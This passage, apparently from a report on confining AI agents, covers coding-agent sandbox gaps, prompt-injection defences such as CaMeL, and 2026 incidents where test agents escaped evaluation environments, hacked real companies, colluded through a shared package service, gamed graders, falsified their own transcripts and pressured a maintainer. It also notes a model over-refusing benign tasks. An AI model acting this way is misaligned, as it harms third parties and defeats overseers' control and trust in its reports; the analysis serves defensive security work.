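The loss of speed was slight, and the Little Bird's safety pilot noticed no difference in how it flew. Redesigning the software was a bigger burden. After 16 months of work, the rebuilt quadcopter still had only about 80 percent of its original ability to follow a route by GPS. On the Little Bird, Boeing's engineers had to split a large program into compartments and rewrite parts of it. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, running the old program on seL4 in one piece would have added no security by itself, because an intruder in any part of it could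 still have reached the rest.

In a later DARPA programme, Collins Aerospace (2025) ran existing drone software on seL4 without modifying it, in a simulation that used real hardware. This takes much less work than modifying the software, and it can protect other software on the same computer, but it does not protect the parts of the drone software from one another.

Proofs about software are quickly becoming easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Makers may soon be able to prove properties of much more than a kernel. People will still have to decide which properties are worth proving, and check that the hardware and configuration match the proofs' assumptions.

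## How AI agents are said to be confined, 2023 to 2026

Companies that sell AI agents publish documentation describing what an agent can reach, but not proofs like seL4's. Unlike most of what aircraft and car makers have published, this documentation also lists what the restrictions don't cover. The most detailed covers coding agents, which write and run software on a programmer's computer. Two of the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

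According to OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, code that an agent writes can use whatever files, credentials and network connections its environment has. An agent that a programmer runs without restrictions therefore has about as much power as the programmer, and so does any outsider who manages to give it instructions.

### Sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

Claude Code has a sandbox that the computer's operating system enforces. The user chooses which folders and internet domains the agent's shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) can reach. The limits also apply to any program those commands start. When Anthropic announced the feature, it wrote that restricting the network "prevents a prompt-injected Claude from leaking sensitive information or downloading malware".

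By October 2026 Anthropic was more cautious. Its documentation calls the sandbox "not a complete isolation boundary" and describes several gaps:

- The sandbox is off by default, and it does not work directly on Windows.
- It covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate rules, so a folder that is closed to shell commands may still be open to those tools.
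- Connectors to other services, known as MCP servers, run on the user's machine with the user's full access.
- If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox, unless the user has told it to stop instead.
- If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside. The settings determine whether a person has to approve the retry.

When a programmer says "my agent is sandboxed", this may therefore be true only of the agent's shell commands. Anthropic has disclosed these connections, but its customers may not mention them when they describe the setup to others.

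A user can forbid retries outside the sandbox, but before version 2.1.285 a settings file in the project the agent was working on could allow them again. Programmers often download projects from strangers, so the untrusted side could loosen the barrier, which in this respect made the sandbox an alterable gateway like the Jeep's radio.

For unsupervised work, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends putting the whole agent inside a stronger boundary, such as a container or a virtual machine. A container is a closed-off environment that shares the host computer's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and Anthropic considers it the strongest separation available.

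Either one protects the rest of the computer better than it protects what is inside, because the agent needs the project's files and usually a network connection and some credentials. Anthropic warns that any arrangement with network access can still leak data the agent can read, and that an agent with write access to a project can still damage it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if Codex's own sandbox is switched off inside a container, a malicious project could send out anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials.

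### Network lists, approvals and credentials

Codex has stricter defaults. As of June 2026, its commands had no network access unless the user turned it on, and they could write only to the current project and temporary folders. A read-only mode required approval before Codex edited anything or ran a command. Read-only access prevents damage to files, but an agent that can read a secret and reach the internet can still leak it, so read-only access works best when network access is also blocked.

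Users who need the network can limit it to certain destinations. OpenAI does this for its own staff, whose agents can reach expected sites but need approval for unfamiliar ones. Such a list limits where data can go, but a permitted site may host anyone's account. Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can let data leave, which would be misuse of a permitted channel. It also concedes that software in the sandbox might be able to disguise a forbidden destination as a permitted one, because the filter relies on the name the software supplies. The agent could then reach more than the "approved servers" described in Anthropic's announcement.

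Lists of forbidden commands are weaker still. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a study that tested 1,709 such lists from GitHub. Between 69.0 and 98.6 percent of them failed, depending on the type of bypass. Whoever writes such a list has to think of every dangerous command, whereas a list of permitted commands blocks anything not on it.

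Approval prompts are supposed to ensure that the user sees a risky action and decides whether to allow it before it happens, but people who see too many prompts stop reading them. Rashidi also cites a review of 290 public reports of misuse, which found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to files and constantly approving its actions.

OpenAI and Anthropic now let a second AI model answer some of the approval prompts. OpenAI's reviewer examines only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, and if the review breaks down, the action does not go ahead. Anthropic calls its equivalent "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary", which is accurate because the second model can also make mistakes.

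Narrowly scoped credentials are the most convincing of these measures. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex makes secrets available during environment setup and removes them before the agent starts work. Anthropic's cloud sessions keep the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine and give the agent a more limited credential. An intruder who takes over the agent cannot steal these secrets from it, but can still do everything the limited credential allows.

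### A trust dialog that came too late

When a programmer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether to trust it. The dialog implies that nothing in the project will run until the programmer agrees.

That was false until Anthropic fixed a flaw in version 1.0.111. The flaw let code from an untrusted project run before the user had answered the dialog, according to the US government's vulnerability database, which Rashidi checked. It affected only people who started Claude Code in an untrusted folder, the people the dialog was meant to protect. Its severity is listed in the database as 8.8 out of 10.

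A second flaw also took effect before the user had confirmed trust. It let a malicious project make Claude Code send out data, including the user's Anthropic access keys. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.0.65. Rashidi describes both flaws but does not report any victims.

The design let some actions proceed without waiting for the dialog, so it failed the long-standing requirement that a reference monitor control every access. The dialog itself may have worked perfectly.

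Other companies' agents have had similar problems. The 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin had a category for coding agents. Its rules excluded attacks that only made a model say something forbidden and attacks on agents with their protections turned off. Contestants still demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The makers of Claude Code and Codex already knew about several of the flaws in those two agents.

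### Why the separation fails inside the model

Engineers can repair a dialog. Prompt injection is harder to repair because the failure is inside the model.

An ordinary computer's processor can enforce the separation of instructions from data by letting a region of memory be writable or executable, but not both. This makes it harder for untrusted data to run as a program. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities and security firms, argues that language models have no equivalent, because they process instructions and outside text together in a single stream.

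Developers can put markers around untrusted text and train the model to ignore any instructions between them. This makes the model less likely to follow those instructions but doesn't guarantee that it won't. The paper reports that persistent attackers have repeatedly got past such training and conjectures that they always will.

Nobody can reliably split a language model into compartments the way Boeing's engineers split the Little Bird's software, so any sentence the model reads can influence how the agent uses any of its authority.

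The software around the model often has no internal separation either. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the code that controlled access to files had the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. This code is conventional software, and engineers have known for decades how to separate it.

### An agent that reads email and can also send it

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's new address in his latest email and send him a contract. An outsider has sent an email that appears to come from Bob, with an instruction to send the user's other documents to the outsider. If the model treats that instruction as part of its task, it will look for the documents and send them.

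Most of the measures described above do little to prevent this. A sandbox or virtual machine protects the computer, but the assistant is supposed to have access to the mailbox. The mail server has to be on the list of permitted destinations, so the stolen documents travel over an approved connection. Read-only access would stop the theft, but also stop the assistant from sending the contract.

An approval prompt works if the user notices the extra recipient, but a user who has already approved forty harmless messages that day is less likely to notice. A credential that could send only to known contacts would hinder the outsider, but it would also block messages to Bob, whose address is new.

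The assistant's ability to send email is a misused permitted channel that is unusually hard to filter. BMW could in principle tighten its gateway's filter, but the assistant's harmful and useful messages are both emails with an attachment, sent by the same program with the same permissions. They differ in who wanted them sent, which the mail server cannot detect.

### Two models and a plan

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), the programmer Simon Willison proposed moving the separation outside the model. In his design, one model has privileges, takes instructions from the user, and never reads untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads the emails but has no tools. When the first model needs something from an email, ordinary software gets it from the second model and stores it under a label. The first model can use the label in later steps without seeing what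 it stands for.

The outsider's instruction to send other documents now fails. The quarantined model may follow it but cannot send anything, and the privileged model never receives it.

In a related design, plan-then-execute, the agent decides on all its steps before it reads anything from outside, then carries them out in order. An outsider can affect the content that passes through the steps but cannot add a new one. In June 2025, eleven researchers from organizations including IBM, Google, Microsoft and ETH Zurich published a collection of such designs, which they said "constrain the actions of agents to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". Willison (2025) quoted this description with approval in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*.

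Researchers at Google DeepMind found a flaw in the two-model design, which protects the sequence of steps but not the data those steps use. The quarantined model still reads the outsider's email, so it might return the outsider's address instead of Bob's. The privileged model would then carry out a correct plan but send the contract to the wrong person.

### How CaMeL works

Google DeepMind's answer, published in 2025, is CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". It keeps the two models and adds rules about data (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. In the contract example, the program would fetch Bob's latest email, use the quarantined model to extract the address from it, fetch the contract, and send it to that address.

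A separate piece of conventional software, the interpreter, runs the program. It tags every value with its source and who may read it, and anything calculated from that value inherits the tags. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted because it came from an email, even though a model extracted it and it looks like any other address.

Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a rule written for that tool. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes these rules as small functions that check the requested action, its inputs and their tags, and return "allow" or "deny". A rule for sending email might allow a message if the user already trusts the recipient, and otherwise ask the user. This is a better use of the user's attention than asking them to approve every routine message.

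The interpreter is much closer to a reference monitor than a trained model is, because it is ordinary software that gives the same answer every time and that engineers can inspect. Willison called CaMeL the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. He contrasted it with detectors that catch 99 percent of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade because an attacker will look for the other 1 percent.

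### What CaMeL achieves and what it gives up

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models on a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. A coordinating agent divided each task among several specialised agents. The researchers attempted 949 prompt injections for each model, with and without CaMeL.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
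|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On average, CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 12.9 percent to 0.2 percent. The two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, resisted nearly all the attacks without it. This is weak evidence that better models will make such designs unnecessary, because the benchmark's attacks do not adapt to the model they face. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's score does not show general resistance, since adaptive attackers have beaten every leading model in larger tests.

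Claude Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks when they contained no attack. The researchers suspect that it associated the benchmark with attacks and became overcautious.

CaMeL lowered agents' success rate on a separate benchmark of professional tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The rate fell partly because the privileged model has to write its whole program without seeing the data the program will handle, a task that stronger models do better.

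Estimates of how many tasks an agent can still complete under CaMeL vary widely. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite an early result of 67 percent on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on the same benchmark and reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30 percent), against 59 for the paper's own rival system. The difference between the two percentages probably reflects different models and set-ups, and neither is a good forecast for a particular product.

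The rules about data seem to account for much of the drop in completed tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched them off and relied only on the separation between the two models. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tested the same setup on banking tasks, and 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with one of the models, presumably because those attacks changed the data but not the plan. With the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only about half as many tasks. If a company says only that its agent "uses CaMeL", customers therefore cannot know what the agent is protected against.

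Some tasks defeat CaMeL's design whatever the settings. When a user tells an agent to follow the instructions in a file, the file is supposed to control the agent. In two of the banking trials with the rules off, the privileged model answered such a request by writing a program that would carry out any instructions it found, which removed the separation. A request to pay the bill in an attached document raises a similar problem, because the document legitimately determines who gets the money. CaMeL's threat model excludes that case.

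CaMeL's rules also apply only to one action at a time, and it has no natural way to express a rule that something *must* happen. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires its agent to resolve or escalate every incident before it finishes. Their extension of CaMeL checks the whole program before it starts and prompts the model to correct any plan that would break such a rule.

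Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company with an interest in selling improvements, list further drawbacks of CaMeL. It needs extra calls to a model, which add delay and expense, and somebody has to write and maintain a rule for every tool. It also treats whatever the user types as trusted. An observer might infer a secret from how many times the agent repeats a step, which is similar to the timing leaks that the seL4 proofs left out.

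### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, every attack that got past CaMeL did so when one agent passed work to another. The first agent correctly treated some text as untrusted data, then included it in a request to the second. The second agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, because the first agent was its user.

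The paper also proves that this problem is general. In any hierarchical team of agents with at least one tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data influence what the team does next, even if each agent is secure by itself. The proof assumes only that agents can use their tools and pass on the results, which most useful agents can.

Their remedy gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. With this change, none of the attacks succeeded. It lowered task success on the professional tasks by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

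B. Braun's infusion pump lost its isolation in a similar way when the company connected a trusted bus to a wireless network. A company that adds a second agent to a secure one needs to examine the connection between them as carefully as it examined the first agent.

### Can anyone write the policy?

Many security researchers think that the principles for protecting agents already exist. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) recommends several that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. These include least privilege (giving each component only the access its task needs) and complete mediation (checking every access, not only the first).

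*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat the model the way an operating system treats an unknown program, and enforce the rules outside the model. It analyses eleven attacks on real products, including ChatGPT and Claude Code, and finds that each one exploited a breach of at least one established security principle. In one case, Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but its list of commands that needed no approval mistakenly included one such command.

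Pirch and colleagues reached a similar but less optimistic conclusion. They found that established techniques could fix many of the flaws in the agents they tested, but that some of the agents' abilities were insecure by design.

The main difficulty with these principles is that somebody must state in advance what the agent may do. The developer of a phone app can list the permissions it needs because the app does a fixed set of jobs. An agent might book a flight in the morning and reorganise a company's accounts in the afternoon, and it may learn what the second job involves only when it is halfway through. The rules that people most want, such as "do not share sensitive data", also depend on words that have no formal definition.

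Supporters of the systems approach acknowledge this. Zhang and colleagues concede that fixed, handwritten policies "quickly become inadequate", and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes writing reliable policies as an unsolved research problem. A model could write a policy for each task, but the protection would then depend on a model's judgement again. The paper calls for software that translates a request into formal rules and verifies the translation, but acknowledges that ordinary language is too ambiguous for the translation to be fully verified.

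*AgentDyn* (2026) provides the best evidence for the pessimists. It introduced 60 open-ended tasks, which averaged about seven steps and usually involved several applications. In every task the agent had to revise its plan partway through and follow some helpful instructions from third parties, such as a website. Agents using defences that depend on an initial plan, including CaMeL, completed far fewer of these tasks, and the paper concludes that none of the defences it tested is acceptable for real use.

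That result is less surprising given that the tasks were chosen because nobody can plan them in advance. It shows that CaMeL is a poor fit for such tasks, but not how common they are in the work people give to agents. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks automatically, also found defences less effective when the user's request was vague.

A company can write a stable policy for an agent that files expense claims, and the old principles should work well there. It is harder to write one for an agent told to "look after my inbox while I'm away". Firm limits are still possible, such as never sending an attachment to a new address, but they would rule out some of what the user wanted. The disagreement is largely about whether customers will accept agents that refuse such work, which benchmarks cannot measure.

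A more basic objection is that a sufficiently capable agent will find a way through any barrier. This has become harder to dismiss since several incidents in 2026 in which agents got out of supposedly sealed test environments. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the best-known incident does not discredit the principles, because the barriers involved did not apply them completely. The reply is fair, but like the defence of air gaps after Stuxnet, it risks becoming impossible to refute.

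## AI test environments said to be sealed, 2026

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can break into computers by having it attack practice targets. They usually switch off the filters that would block such work, to measure everything the model can do. Such a test is safe only if the agent cannot reach a real computer. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that agents under test had reached the internet and broken into real companies' systems.

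In these cases, the agent was the untrusted system, and the systems at risk belonged to outsiders who did not know about the tests.

### OpenAI's package service

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a piece of secret data on the target machine. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes the test setting as an "isolated environment", separate from its internal systems and from the public internet.

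Each agent worked in its own container, which had no direct connection to the internet. Agents often need to install software, but OpenAI did not want the containers to contact public software libraries directly. It therefore gave them access to Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI ran inside its research network. The machine running Artifactory was connected to the internet, so it could fetch packages from outside and pass them to the containers.

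OpenAI wrote afterwards that the lack of "direct internet access" had proved insufficient because agents could reach and exploit shared services. The claim of isolation was true only of direct connections. OpenAI allowed the use of Artifactory for installing software, but flaws in it let agents send their own requests to the outside world, making it a misused permitted channel. It was also an alterable gateway, because agents repeatedly gained administrator control of it.

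### Three warnings

The trouble began in training runs rather than security tests. On 8 May an agent working on a spreadsheet task could not reach the files it needed, and tried unsuccessfully to get them through Artifactory, a package service. On 12 May another agent with a missing file left a note on the service asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

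Around that time a team inside OpenAI noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the board.

The second warning came on 27 June, a day after agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

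Agents then sent Artifactory so much traffic that it failed late on 4 July. An alert the next day led responders to unauthorised accounts and other signs that somebody had taken over the service. OpenAI took it offline, brought up a fresh copy, blocked the flaw and withdrew the credential all the agents shared. It resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July.

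OpenAI had repaired the flaw it knew about but left Artifactory in the test environment, which had made the flaw dangerous. It removed Artifactory only after the break-in at Hugging Face. At Browns Ferry, by contrast, TVA unplugged the pump controllers before restarting the reactor.

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. But the responders on 27 June already knew that agents were communicating through a shared service and using it to reach other machines. They apparently saw this as odd behaviour in a test rather than a breach of the test's isolation.

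### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 9 July, an agent that had gained full control of its own virtual machine tried to reach the internet directly, and OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then got out through Artifactory. Like the firewall at Davis-Besse, the controls worked only on the route they covered.

Over the next few days agents found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online, and combined them with flaws in the company's own systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. They went from access to a single server to administrative access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. During the intrusion they used other people's accounts and applications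 at two other companies to store files and relay traffic.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It cut off access on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July, and it told the public on 21 July.

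OpenAI had begun investigating after an alert on 19 July about an attack on OpenAI itself. According to the company's timeline, the alert came at 12:03 UTC and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took control of the machine Artifactory ran on. OpenAI does not report that agents interfered with the monitoring tool, but an intruder who can reach both a barrier and its alarm may be able to disable them together, a danger familiar from the Saudi petrochemical plant.

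OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. The incident is still the strongest grade of evidence that isolation failed, because agents broke into production systems that another company was using.

### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI invited three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a second failure of isolation. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another as well as from the internet, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

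This second failure took much less ingenuity than the first. According to METR, agents could post to the main board with only the permissions they needed to install packages, and Artifactory does not seem designed to keep its users' activity separate. Like the pumps at Browns Ferry, agents that OpenAI regarded as independent therefore depended on one shared service. Together, the agents achieved things that METR thinks a single agent probably could not have.

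Most of the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of those discussed on the board. Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method, so they did not simply submit it.

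METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how this scorer worked. OpenAI gives more weight to their search for ready-made solutions. The agents did not need to break in, even to cheat. METR understands that OpenAI had never set up the check they were trying to fool, so they could have passed by submitting the calculated flags.

METR's researchers also found 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those they examined, in which an agent had falsified the record of its own actions. All the examples they found were small experiments. The falsifications are still a bad sign for future investigations, which will rely on such transcripts to establish what an agent did. METR could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

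The investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information, although METR says the text notes any important removals. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much of the reading. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on that same model, and the rest ran on an internal research model. METR also admits that some of its drafting decisions reflected a worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in.

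The investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. Outsiders therefore have good independent evidence of what the agents did, but they rely mostly on OpenAI's account of how the environment was built and who ignored which warning. OpenAI has published a great deal that embarrasses it, unlike most aircraft makers.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude broke into the systems of real organisations in six of those runs. The six runs made up three incidents, the earliest from April.

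All three took place in test environments built by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for AI developers. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and Anthropic says that neither knew. This was an undeclared connection, with no barrier for Claude to defeat.

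- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of the company's data.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in the public library for the programming language Python. Fifteen real systems installed it during the hour or so that it was available. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials taken from it to get further into that company's systems.
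- In one run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The two organisations that Anthropic reached before its announcement had not noticed anything. Anthropic had not noticed either until it went looking. By then, the claim of "no internet access" had been false for at least three months of testing.

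In cars and power plants, a false claim of isolation misleads the people who rely on it. In these AI tests, it also misled the untrusted system. An agent told that nothing around it is real can easily justify attacking whatever it finds, so the claim made the consequences worse when isolation failed.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software around the model, and alignment means trying to make a model's behaviour match what people want.) In Anthropic's view, Claude had mostly done what it was told, under a false belief that Anthropic had given it. Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

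A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identified two alignment problems in addition to the operational one. The models seemed to have interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they had been willing to do harm for a narrow task.

On 9 September Anthropic published a fuller assessment, in which it called the two problems "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". The company said it should not have made such strong claims in July about what Claude believed, because its main evidence was what Claude had written. Researchers had since edited the evidence the models saw and rerun them from points partway through the incidents. When the researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

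The research model that stopped by itself in the July account kept attacking in most of its reruns, so Anthropic now thinks it may have stopped only by luck. Opus 4.7 did somewhat better, because it attacked much less often when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. The September account also says Opus 4.7 deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July account did not mention.

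Anthropic later found a fourth incident while collecting transcripts for METR, which is to investigate all four. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. The July review had missed this run. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. The fourth incident brought the total to seven runs and extended the period in which nobody noticed the open connection to about half a year.

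The operational explanation was correct. Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, which is enough to show that the isolation claim was false. The alignment problems affect how much harm follows once a barrier has failed. A company that expects its model to stop when it finds a gap in the isolation has less reason to check for gaps, but the reruns suggest that Anthropic could not have relied on its model to stop.

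### Meta and the same evaluator

On 5 August Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test. A spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" that had "inadvertently" given the model internet access (quoted in Willison, 2026). Irregular told Reuters that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before, and that no model had escaped from a sandbox (report carried by Shepparton News). Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also distinguished these errors from OpenAI's case, in which an agent had found its own way out.

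Two competing developers had therefore relied on the same supplier's environment, and both had believed something false about it. Hiring an outside evaluator provides a second check, but the developer then makes an isolation claim about machines it did not set up. CERT Polska found a similar problem at the Polish heating plant, which was exposed through a private network that someone else had configured.

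Little is publicly known about Meta's incident. The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had altered the other company's internal systems. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective once it had the facts. In a letter to Meta's chief executive on 7 August, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned the company's sandboxing, its monitoring and its rules for testing models with reduced safeguards. She wrote that the model had "gained unauthorized internet access", which suggests that it forced its way out, but according to Irregular the connection was already open.

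### The institute that left the internet on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident, though it had not claimed that its tests were isolated. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two simulated networks in which agents from seven models attempted a security challenge 122 times. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents went beyond the test and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

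In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm, although it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

AISI stresses that no model escaped. It had put virtual machines between the agents and its own systems, and reports that no agent tried to break out. AISI misjudged what the agents would do with the internet access they were allowed. According to Out-Law's summary of the institute's longer technical report, nobody had "explicitly told" the agents what not to do online. AISI had accepted that risk with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider it soon enough.

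This was misuse of a permitted channel, so even a perfect sandbox would not have prevented it. One agent also left public messages and reusable accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them. As at OpenAI, separate containers did not keep the runs apart, because agents in one run could write to a place that agents in other runs could read.

AISI's detection was faster than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. On 28 July its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from, and the institute ended every run within an hour. But the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and nobody had been watching the test itself.

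### Real websites, October 2026

Anthropic has since reported milder behaviour outside the security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, sorts it into four categories:

- running commands on a server by way of a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
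- getting around limits in Claude's own tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and that it considers these cases much less severe than the earlier ones. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the company withheld the organisations' names and many details, partly at their request. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also stopped giving models live web access in its internal evaluations.

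Only the last category involves a limit that Anthropic had placed on its own agent. In the other three, Claude had legitimate access to the website but did something there that it should not have. They show the same weakness as the AISI case, in a more ordinary setting. By August, METR had documented 44 incidents involving agents from the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That total includes agents that faked results or acted against their users' wishes, so it is not a count of isolation failures.

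### Checking the seal

Anthropic now asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to confirm, before each evaluation, that the sandbox has no internet access. This is an obvious and easy remedy for the Irregular incidents, since anyone who had tried to open a web page from inside one of those machines would have discovered the mistake.

OpenAI's containers would have passed the same check, because they had no direct connection. Anthropic therefore also recommends a harder test, in which testers tell the model to try to escape before the evaluation begins, and to stop and report if it succeeds. This should be done under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox with no internet access. DARPA tested its helicopter in a similar way, by giving attackers control of the camera compartment and asking them to break out of it. Since an evaluation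 may involve thousands of runs, Anthropic recommends extended testing rather than a single escape attempt.

Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution, since this affects security as well as test quality. Unsolvable tasks contributed to the failure at OpenAI, and AISI found that some of its own prompts had led agents to believe, wrongly, that they had no legitimate way to complete the task.

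### Several independent controls

Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. OpenAI had more layers, but agents got around them through one shared service. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines, with separate network controls for the sandbox and the whole cluster. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services, and preventing a compromised machine from changing its own network limits.

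OpenAI's new rule is better worded than its old claim because it bars high-risk agents from "direct or transitive" internet access, and "transitive" covers the route through Artifactory. However, the rule still lets them use a service that supplies stored copies of web pages when a task requires it. In May, agents used OpenAI's web cache to create a repository on Hugging Face and to set up a relay to the wider internet. The new claim therefore depends on how well any such service is limited.

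Every plan includes more monitoring. Anthropic has a classifier that blocks an action and ends the task if a model appears to be probing its sandbox or unexpectedly gets online. AISI is building real-time monitoring for its tests and will require staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. OpenAI says its current system, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

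Such estimates are easier to achieve for an incident that everybody has already studied. Anthropic's results were also mixed. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents, but some monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because they too accepted the model's insistence that everything was simulated. Those monitors relied on the model's own account of events, so they were not independent of it.

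On 27 June, the alarm went off but people let the test continue, so detection was not OpenAI's main problem then either. OpenAI has also changed its rule for responding to alerts, and now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

### Instructions in place of claims

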